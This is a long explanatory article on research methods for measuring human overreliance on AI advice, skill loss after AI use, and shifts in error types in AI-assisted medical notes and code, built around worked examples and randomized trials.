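The participants' expectations could also have inflated the estimate. All five were co-authors, knew when they had the agent, and may have expected it to help. Someone with that expectation might unintentionally persist less when working alone. Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge this risk and published detailed logs of the sessions, but the logs can't show how hard someone was trying. They also made sure that nobody had to reproduce a paper they had seen during selection. The participants were data scientists who study AI agents, so they are probably better at using them than most researchers.

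## How do trials detect overreliance?

To detect overreliance, researchers have to separately score the cases where the AI was wrong. Most trials report one average over all their cases, and in that average the gains from the AI's right answers can mask the harm from its wrong ones. In the Boston Consulting Group trial, researchers could tell that GPT-4 had misled consultants because they knew its answer was wrong and how often consultants solved the case without it.

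The AI's advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or not.

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows the AI | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance, if the person would have done better alone |
| Person does not follow the AI | Underreliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

Accepting a wrong suggestion from an AI is overreliance only if the person would have avoided the mistake unaided. A doctor who would have made the same mistake anyway loses nothing by copying it from the AI. Many researchers leave this condition out. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used an older definition, which counts every wrong suggestion a person accepts as overreliance.

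In this invented example, people work through 100 cases with and without an AI that is right on 80 of them.

| Cases solved | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 60 | 14 | 74 |
| People with AI | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| AI alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The AI led people to solve ten more of the cases it got right and six fewer of the 20 it got wrong. A trial that reported only the totals would show a gain of four cases. People using the AI failed on 12 of the 20 cases it got wrong, so the older definition could put overreliance at 12, even though people working alone failed on six of the same 20.

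In this example, underreliance loses more cases than overreliance. If people with the AI had followed it whenever it was right and kept their own answers whenever it was wrong, they would have solved 80 + 14 = 94 cases. They solved 78, losing ten cases by rejecting correct advice and six by accepting wrong advice. If they had copied the AI every time, they would have solved 80.

To reach 94, people would have to know who was right in every disagreement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) sets a more realistic standard, the best score anyone could get by combining the information in the person's own prediction and the AI's.

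People also often reject good advice outside invented examples. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that in roughly 75% of studies on the subject, people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. It also reports that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

### What would people have done alone?

The simplest way to learn someone's unaided answer is to ask for it before showing the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did this. The researchers can then see every change of mind, and they usually summarize the changes with two ratios:

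Relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong

If people in the example changed their answers only to match the AI's, their relative AI reliance was 10/20, or 50%, and their relative self-reliance was 8/14, or 57%. Someone with perfect judgement would score 100% on both. Neither ratio includes cases where the first answer matched the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or already agreed with it.

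Asking participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's changes how they use the advice. They have something to compare it with, and may also be reluctant to abandon their own answer. Overreliance will therefore probably look lower than it would in an office where people read the AI's draft first. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, defend the method because paid online participants have little reason to think about a question if the advice is already on the screen, which can make overreliance look artificially high. Which procedure is more realistic depends on whether people in the workplace would think about the question before looking at the AI's answer. The order matters even more when the AI is given the person's answer, because Everett and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to repeat it.

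After enough cases, the first answers may no longer be independent of the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 46 people judged whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with an AI's advice. For half of the 120 patients, the advice came from a model that suggested dengue too often because it was trained mostly on dengue cases. As participants worked through those patients, they chose dengue more and more often even before they saw the advice. The researchers added this analysis after registering their plan, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that in a long session the baseline can include some of the AI's influence.

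A control arm avoids these problems because the people in it never see the AI. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a design in which researchers randomize whether the decision-maker sees the AI's recommendation in each case, then compare decisions made by people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. But if the same person decides cases with and without the recommendation, carry-over is still a risk.

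The other drawback of a control arm is that it shows only the net change. In the worked example, the number of solved cases fell from 14 to 8 where the AI was wrong. The AI may have misled people on six cases and made no difference to the rest. The totals would be the same if it had misled them on 12 cases and helped them on six others, for instance because an obviously wrong suggestion made them think again.

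### Planting errors

An AI tends to make mistakes on hard cases, where people also do badly. Researchers can separate the effect of bad advice from the difficulty of the case by altering the AI's output, so that some participants see good advice and others see bad advice on the same case.

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's group, whose other trial in Pakistan found a large benefit from GPT-4o, used this design in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to solve six vignettes. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and checking its output. Half could consult GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes.

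Physicians offered the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered the corrupted advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants did not have to consult the AI, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% in each arm did, so the errors probably had a larger effect on those who read them.

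The researchers conclude that the errors caused automation bias, or undue deference to a machine. The trial clearly shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but it had no third arm without AI, so it can't show how many physicians would have done better alone. If the 14 points are an average over all six vignettes and come entirely from the three corrupted ones, physicians lost about 28 points on each of those. In the group's other trial, physicians with similar training scored 27.5 points lower without GPT-4o than with it. Losing useful advice could therefore explain most of the drop, even if nobody believed a wrong suggestion. The comparison is loose, because scores in the other trial were much lower and its vignettes may have been harder.

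An experiment with 27 radiologists has the same limitation, because it compared wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice. According to Sánchez, Dratsch and colleagues had the radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The fall to 19.8% is so steep that the loss of correct advice is unlikely to explain all of it.

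A smaller study that Sánchez reviews did measure unaided performance. Ten British breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This is overreliance in the strict sense, because the missing prompts led the readers to do worse than they would have alone.

It is less clear that people follow wrong advice because it comes from a machine. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally. Researchers need a comparison like this before they call an effect "automation bias", because people also follow bad advice from colleagues.

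Planted errors also work for tasks like writing and planning. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put plausible misinformation into a chatbot's answers while 77 people solved a quiz, summarized an article and planned a trip. They measured overreliance by how much of the misinformation ended up in the finished work, and recorded every click, scroll and paste. People who relied heavily on the chatbot tended to skip the instructions and paste whole sections. Some of them had doubts and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but then accepted the false answer. The finished work alone would not have shown those doubts.

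### Do explanations and warnings help?

Having the AI explain its answers might reduce overreliance, because users could then check its reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with GPT-4's answers in one of three formats. They neither added errors to GPT-4's answers nor corrected its mistakes.

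| Format of GPT-4's answer | GPT-4's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' agreement when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses with reasons | 65% | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points higher than radiologists without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

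The figures in the last column don't support that conclusion very well. Radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time whether or not GPT-4 had spelled out its reasoning. Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning must come from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned that way. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but it was no longer significant when they included only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. That restriction excluded many of the cases where the format could have mattered most.

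The 80% for lists is more striking. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. But GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong on seven of the 20 cases when it wrote lists and on four when it reasoned step by step, so radiologists in the two arms saw different sets of errors. The errors in the lists may have been more believable. The researchers also counted any match with GPT-4's diagnosis as following it, which includes mistakes radiologists would have made anyway. Planting the same errors in all three formats would have made the formats much easier to compare.

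Bo and colleagues asked 400 people to answer difficult logic questions from a law school entrance test and to count the beans in photographs of jars. They randomly varied whether GPT-4o's advice was good or bad. Some participants also saw a warning that the model could be wrong, highlighting on words the model generated with low confidence, or hints instead of a direct answer. These measures reduced overreliance, but they generally made people less willing to take good advice too. Only the warning improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions.

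Reducing overreliance can also reduce the total number of cases people solve. In the worked example, suppose a warning halves the AI's influence on every case. People then solve 65 of the 80 cases where the AI is right and 11 of the 20 where it is wrong. They lose three cases to overreliance instead of six, but their total falls from 78 to 76.

### How realistic are planted errors?

Qazi's group corrupted half of the vignettes in one arm, and von Felten and colleagues chose their cases so that half of the advice was wrong. Few people would keep using an assistant that failed that often, and such a high error rate makes AI look more harmful than it is. In the worked example, AI raises people's success rate from 75% to 87.5% where it is right and lowers it from 70% to 40% where it is wrong. If those two effects stay the same, the overall effect depends on how often the AI errs.

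| AI's error rate | Overall effect of having the AI |
|---|---|
| 5% | +10.4 points |
| 20% | +4.0 points |
| 30% | −0.3 points |
| 50% | −8.8 points |

The AI's error rate also determines whether it is sensible to defer to it. With errors in 20% of cases, the example has 20 cases where the AI is right and the person wrong, and 14 where the reverse is true. Someone who can't tell which of them is right should therefore go with the AI. If the AI erred in half the cases, the same person would be right and the AI wrong in about 35 of every 100 cases, and the reverse would be true in about 13, so she should trust her own judgment. A physician who reasonably defers to AI in daily practice, and keeps doing so in a trial with many planted errors, will look overreliant.

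Participants may also become suspicious of the AI. When von Felten and colleagues' participants used the model that kept suggesting dengue, their relative AI reliance averaged 12%, compared with 55% for the balanced model, although both models gave wrong advice equally often. Many had apparently noticed the pattern and stopped following the model's advice, even when it was right. Such suspicion makes people accept fewer errors than they would from a tool they trusted, which biases the result in the opposite direction from the high error rate. The two biases may partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much.

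Planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. A diagnosis that a researcher swaps in may clash with the rest of the text, but researchers often write errors to be plausible. Other parts of the set-up can matter as much as the errors. Liu and colleagues set time limits that participants could meet only with the chatbot's help, and told them that their pay might be cut if they didn't use it or take the work seriously. Some of the copying in the study was probably a response to those rules.

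The best argument for planting errors is that rare errors take much longer to study in any other way. In Qazi's trial, 22 physicians each faced three corrupted vignettes, which gave researchers 66 chances to observe how a physician handles bad advice. If the AI erred naturally in 2% of cases, researchers would need 3,300 vignettes to get the same 66 errors, or 150 for each physician. At the trial's pace of 12.5 minutes per vignette, each physician would need about 31 hours instead of 75 minutes. Invented cases also put no patients at risk. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of automation bias in breast imaging, argues that language models can now write realistic cases cheaply enough for hospitals to test how clinicians respond to an AI before adopting it.

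Researchers can make the errors more natural without waiting for them to occur. They can run the AI on thousands of old cases with known answers, then mix cases it got wrong with cases it got right. They need a control arm that solves the same cases unaided, because the AI's real mistakes are likely to be on harder cases. They can then weight the results for right and wrong advice by the AI's true error rate, as in the table above.

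That calculation still assumes that people treat an error the same way whether they see one in every two cases or one in every 50. Researchers could test this by randomizing the error rate, so that some participants see one wrong answer in 30 cases and others see ten. They could then compare how the two groups handle the same wrong answer.

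## Does working with AI erode skill?

Suppose an endoscopist has spent months with an AI that marks suspicious tissue on her screen, and she finds less of it on a day when the AI is off. This decline, which many people would call deskilling, could have several causes. She may have lost an ability through lack of practice. If she trained with the AI, she may never have acquired the ability, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* and other medical papers call "never-skilling". Or she may still have the ability but have done badly that day because she is used to waiting for the AI's prompts. In that case, her performance might recover after a few sessions without AI, while a trainee who never learned to spot the tissue would need teaching.

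### Take the AI away, then test everyone

Researchers can measure the effect of AI on skill by randomly assigning people to practise with or without it, then testing everyone without it. In this invented example, trainees take a test before and after several weeks of practice, and the AI adds 25 points to anyone's score while they use it.

| | Practised without AI | Practised with AI |
|---|---|---|
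| Unaided test before practice | 50 | 50 |
| Last practice session | 70 | 85 |
| Unaided test after practice | 70 | 60 |

A trial that ended with the last practice session would show that AI raised scores by 15 points. That figure is 25 points of help from AI minus a 10-point shortfall in skill, and only the unaided test can separate the two. The fall from 85 to 60 is not in itself evidence of harm, because trainees who had learned as much as the control arm would also have dropped by 25 points, from 95 to 70. Both groups gained skill, the trainees with AI by 10 points and the others by 20, which researchers can tell only because they tested everyone at the start. Another test some weeks later would show whether the difference lasts.

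*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants worked in three phases, and AI was available only in the second. Between the first phase and the last, people without AI sped up by 1.95 correct items per minute, compared with 1.32 for people who could get AI help cheaply. Both groups improved, but the evidence that they differed is weak (one-sided p just under 0.10).

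### School students with a chatbot or a tutor

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tested nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without notes or laptops.

The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with notes and textbooks only (the control arm), with a plain chatbot running GPT-4, or with a guarded tutor running the same model. The tutor's prompt contained the correct solutions, common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints instead of answers. Each tool's figure in the table is the control arm's average plus the tool's estimated effect.

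| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbooks | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Students with the plain chatbot did 48% better in practice than the control arm but 17% worse in the exam. The exam difference is 5.4 percentage points, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 10 points. Students with the guarded tutor did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam. Only the AI classes had laptops, which might have distracted students, but the tutor classes did no worse than the control arm.

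When the researchers asked the plain chatbot for answers, it was right only 51% of the time, so it could have taught students mistakes. But reasoning errors, the most common kind, made little difference. Exam scores fell about as much on problems where GPT-4 usually reasoned correctly as on the others. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the chatbot as a "crutch", asking it for solutions instead of working them out. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on these problems, but students could still copy its answers.

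The students did not notice the effect. Those who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the tutor thought they had done better in the exam, so a survey asking students how much they had learned would have missed the harm.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied adults learning something new for work. In their trial at Anthropic, 52 developers who knew Python had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Everyone could search the web, and half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could write both programs on request. All 52 developers then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used.

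In the trial reported in Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), developers who had used AI averaged 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for those who had not used it. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. Its effect size implies a confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 points, so AI probably reduced learning, but the trial was too small to measure the reduction precisely.

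The developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.39). But four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time on the second program, so the averages may understate the time saved.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Developers without AI typically ran into three errors while programming, compared with one for those with AI. Shen and Tamkin suspect that the group without AI learned from fixing their errors. They also watched the screen recordings and sorted developers by how they used the assistant.

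| Use of the AI | Developers | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

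The 12 developers in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the control arm's 67%. But the developers chose how to use AI, and those who wanted to understand the code might have scored well above 67% without it, so AI may still harm people who ask for explanations.

To find out whether the way people use AI affects their skills, researchers would have to randomize how they use it, as Bastani and colleagues did by giving some classes a tutor that withheld answers. Another experiment, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), gave people feedback on how they were using an AI assistant. They handed less work to it, and their unaided scores ended up close to, but no higher than, those of people who never had AI.

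Shen and Tamkin had difficulty keeping AI out of the control group and the quiz. In the first pilot, 35% of the developers assigned to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter instructions cut this only to about 25%, so they moved to a platform where they could record screens. They expect newer coding agents to reduce learning further, because agents leave less for the developer to do. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

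### Does the effect last?

The students and developers took their tests within minutes of losing the AI, when a temporary dip in performance is most likely. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) shows how such a dip might arise. Participants did 12 practice problems with or without AI, then three more without it. On those three, the people who had practiced with AI solved fewer and skipped more than those who had practiced without it. Some may have been unwilling to go back to doing the work themselves.

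The experiment may also exaggerate the harm. The researchers excluded people who could not solve basic fraction problems, but such people in the AI group could pass by submitting the AI's answers. The AI group may therefore have kept weaker participants whom the researchers would have removed from the control group.

A trial with a delayed test found that AI helped students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. On an unaided test soon afterwards, students who had been free to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the control arm, which averaged 56.3%. The test had five questions, so the gain was about a third of a question per student. On the delayed test a week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead.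 More students broke the rules on the first test in the AI arm than in the control arm, but the researchers estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

The goals researchers set may explain some of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them according to performance. Shen and Tamkin's developers knew a quiz was coming, but were told to work as fast as possible and received a flat fee. In the Turkish school, practice scores counted towards grades, so copying an answer could immediately help a student's grade. The type of knowledge may matter too. A chatbot can explain how carbon capture works, but learning to debug probably takes practice.

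### Colonoscopy in Poland

These trials are about learning, so they can't show whether experienced people lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence on that is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps during colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before and 22.4% after, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

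The study was observational. The centres were taking part in a randomized trial that switched the AI on or off by date, but all 19 endoscopists worked at centres that had introduced it, so there was no comparison group to show how detection would have changed without AI.

The fall may have had other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have hurried. The researchers had no record of how long each examination of the bowel took, which might have revealed hurrying. The fall remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for differences they had not recorded. The two centres with the highest initial rates also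 had the largest falls, which would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.

Critics also point out that other measures of detection did not fall significantly, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43. That is almost the same proportion as the main measure, though the estimate was less certain. The number of advanced adenomas stayed the same, but endoscopists found few in either period.

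After the AI was introduced, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with it and 22.4% without it, so a trial comparing the two would show a gain of 2.9 points. Both rates were below the 28.4% from before the AI was introduced. If using the AI had made endoscopists worse at working without it, the trial's control arm would be artificially weak and the trial would overstate the benefit, but the comparison would be fair if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

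Even if AI caused the fall, three months seems a short time for endoscopists with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose their ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists became less motivated and focused when working without AI, which might be temporary. A longer observational study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed endoscopists at a single centre for three years. They learned rather than lost skill, a result that a commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls reassuring.

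### Randomized evidence on clinicians

Sánchez's October 2026 review found no randomized trial that tested clinicians' unaided skill after a period with AI. The closest randomized evidence comes from *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which medical novices diagnosed lung cancer from CT scans. In one experiment, some novices saw an AI's assessment for the first 15 of 30 cases, and nobody saw it for the last 15. On those last cases, novices who had used the AI were 10 percentage points more accurate than those who had never had it (95% confidence interval 6 to 14).

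This AI estimated the probability of cancer and pointed out features of the scan, but the novices still had to make the diagnosis. Its estimates were mostly correct, so novices could use them to check their own judgement. In a second experiment, novices who had trained with AI and then worked without it were right 71% of the time, compared with 68% for those who never had it, but they seemed to miss slightly more of the cancers. Neither experiment can show whether an experienced radiologist would lose skill over several years.

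### Does lost skill matter if the AI is always there?

Shen and Tamkin mention the example of accounting software, which took over much of accountants' arithmetic and let them spend more time on tax strategy. Doctors' core skill might similarly shift from memorizing facts to checking AI output, a possible future described in *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*.

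Outages alone are a fairly weak reason to worry about average performance. In the invented example, people who practised with AI score 85 with it and 60 without it, while the others score 70. The AI would have to be unavailable more than 60% of the time for the first group to do worse on average. Outages matter more where a single bad performance can be disastrous. Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot so that they could still fly safely when it failed.

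People also need skill while using AI, to catch its mistakes. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and the person checking it catches 60% of the errors, leaving 2% of cases wrong. If she loses skill and catches only 40% of the errors, the share left wrong rises to 3%. Shen and Tamkin designed their quiz around the skills needed for this checking. They left out questions on writing code and tested whether developers could read it, debug it and understand the concepts behind it. Losing these skills matters less with better models. If the AI were wrong in only 1% of cases, the same drop in errors caught would raise the final error rate from 0.4% to 0.6%.

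The effect on junior staff's skills could take years to appear, and a trial with only experienced staff would not measure it. An experienced developer who hands her debugging to an AI already knows how to debug, but a junior colleague who does the same may never learn enough to supervise the AI. Their employer gets faster work now but may later struggle to find people who can check the AI's work.

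### Why long trials are scarce

People take months or years to build or lose professional skills, but none of these randomized trials lasted longer than a school term. A longer trial would be expensive, and it would have to keep its control arm away from AI throughout. METR struggled to recruit developers willing to do even some of their tasks without AI. If people who dislike working without it drop out of the control arm, those who remain may no longer be comparable with the AI arm. An employer also has to agree to take the tool away at the end so that the trial can test people's skills without it.

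Skill is hard to measure in ordinary work, too. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 40 colonoscopies each without AI per period. With so few, chance alone could move one endoscopist's detection rate by about 13 percentage points in either direction, so a trial needs many endoscopists or many months.

Researchers could get some of this evidence cheaply by adding a period without AI to trials they already run. At the end of the Kenyan trial, for example, Penda could have switched AI Consult off for everyone for two weeks and asked physicians to grade the notes. This could have shown whether officers who had used the tool had become better or worse at working alone.

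## Does AI remove errors or change their kind?

In the quality study at Penda's Kenyan clinics, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. A count like this weights trivial and dangerous mistakes equally, so it can fall even when the work becomes riskier. In this invented example, the two arms of a trial do the same amount of work.

| | Minor errors | Severe errors | Total | Weighted total |
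|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control arm | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| AI arm | 5 | 4 | 9 | 25 |

The AI arm makes a quarter fewer errors but twice as many severe ones. It does worse on the weighted total, which counts a severe error as five minor ones. If a severe error counts as w minor ones, the arms are equal when 10 + 2w = 5 + 4w, so w = 2.5. AI looks helpful at any lower weight and harmful at any higher one, so researchers who choose the weight after seeing the data can determine which result they report.

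Weighting also makes the result less certain, because it then depends more on a few rare events. Even if AI had no effect on severe errors, at least four of the six would occur in the AI arm about a third of the time. If errors occur independently, the weighted difference of 5 has a 95% confidence interval of about −20 to 30.

### Omissions and false additions

Errors of the same severity can differ in kind. A false addition puts something untrue into the work, such as an invented court case in a legal memo, while an omission leaves out something that belongs there. A colleague who reads the work later can question a false addition, but may have no way of knowing that something is missing.

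AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note, make both kinds of error. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians in California rated 356 drafts from their own 2024 consultations. They also rated the potential harm of each type of error from 0 to 5.

| Type of error | Drafts with the error | Of those, rated 4 or 5 |
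|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (11%) |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (22%) |
| Real information misattributed or wrongly included | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (15%) |

Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations were about twice as likely to be serious, although chance could explain that difference. The study had no control arm, so we can't tell from these figures whether the physicians would have made fewer mistakes writing the notes themselves. The figures also cover only drafts, which physicians could correct before signing.

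Taylor and colleagues combined the ratings into a quality score. Each of four error types (the fourth was bias) contributed 1 − 0.2 × severity, so a perfect draft scored 4. A draft with one error of severity 5, meaning a risk of serious and imminent harm, scored 3.0. A draft with three different types of error, each of severity 2, scored 2.8. The dangerous draft therefore ranked higher, and researchers who used the score in a trial would need to be sure they agreed with that ranking.

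*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared AI's errors with physicians'. For each of 100 hospital stays, physicians rated one summary by a colleague and one by a language model without knowing which was which. They rated overall quality similarly, at 3.77 out of 5 for physicians and 3.67 for the model. But the model's summaries were more concise and less complete, and they had more errors, averaging 2.91 per summary compared with 1.82. Individual errors were about equally harmful. Physicians rated the potential harm of the whole summary as low for both, but higher for the model (0.84 against 0.36, out of 7). The study compared AI alone with physicians alone, so it doesn't show what errors would remain after a physician edited the model's draft.

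### Deciding what counts as an error

Error counts depend heavily on the instructions given to graders. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI models to look for errors in the 565 resulting notes. In further reviews, AI models checked each suspected error against the transcript, with instructions to reject it if there was a defensible reason to. By this strict standard, 31.3% of the notes had at least one error.

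The researchers then had the same model review the suspected errors in about a fifth of the notes again, this time under a lenient instruction. The share it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Neither standard is obviously right, because two clinicians, working on separate samples, upheld nearly all the errors that had passed the strict review but also judged all 13 of the rejected ones they saw to be genuine.

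Applying one standard to every arm does not fully solve the problem, because the comparison still depends on which standard is used. The share of suspected errors that were confirmed was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best under the strict instruction, but only 1.2 times as high under the lenient one, which also reversed the order of the two worst scribes.

Researchers should write down the error categories, the definition of a severe error and the weights before the trial begins. Graders who don't know which arm produced each piece of work can then apply the same rules to all of it. Publishing the count in every category also helps, because readers who disagree with the weights can use their own.

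Written definitions make severity grades more consistent. The companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), reports that two AI models grading the importance of clinical details without a rubric agreed only slightly more often than chance (κ = 0.18). With a written rubric, κ was 0.66, though the researchers had also changed the pair of models and the set of details.

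The same paper found that AI graders often miss omissions. The researchers took accurate notes and made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. AI graders scored the flawed copy lower 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was removed, and guessing would give 50%. If an assistant replaced false additions with omissions, such a grader would report an improvement. Graders did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions.

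### A randomized trial of two scribes

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians at UCLA Health to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a competing scribe called Nabla, or write notes as usual. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. The table shows differences from the control arm, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
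|---|---|---|
| Time writing each note | −1.7% (−9.4 to 5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Burnout and work environment, 10 to 50 (higher is better) | +2.8 (1.3 to 4.4) | +2.7 (1.1 to 4.2) |
| Task load, 0 to 400 | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to 0.4) |
| Work exhaustion, 0 to 4 | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to 0.01) |

Only Nabla clearly saved time, and the saving was small. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the average time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and by 18 seconds in the control arm. Physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, so the saving per use was probably larger. The burnout results look more promising, but they were secondary outcomes from surveys, and the researchers say larger trials need to confirm them. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting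 With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, counts this trial among the best evidence on scribes but rates the certainty about burnout as limited.

The trial's evidence on errors is much weaker than its evidence on time. In the survey, physicians said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" (2.7 out of 5 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla), most commonly omissions and wrong pronouns. They also reported one mild safety event. These ratings cover only notes that a scribe had drafted and depend on physicians noticing the mistakes. To learn whether scribes made the final record better or worse, the researchers would have needed to record visits in all three arms and have blinded graders compare the signed notes with the recordings.

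A second randomized trial, by Afshar and colleagues, assessed documentation with a quality scale. Consultant360 reports average scores between 3.97 and 4.99 out of 5 across the scale's domains. These scores are reassuring about the notes in general, but as the discharge summaries show, documents with similar ratings can contain different numbers of errors.

### Security flaws in code

Code can pass every test of what it is supposed to do and still let an attacker in. The early experiments on this used models that are long obsolete. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five short tasks such as encrypting text or adding a record to a database. They randomly assigned 33 people to have access to an assistant running OpenAI's Codex and 14 to work without it. People with the assistant wrote insecure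 solutions more often on four of the five tasks, and they were also more likely to believe their code was secure.

Perry and colleagues read all the solutions before they defined which flaws made code "insecure" or only "partially secure". This let them include mistakes they had not expected, but the results could also influence the definitions. They dropped a sixth task after finding its wording too vague.

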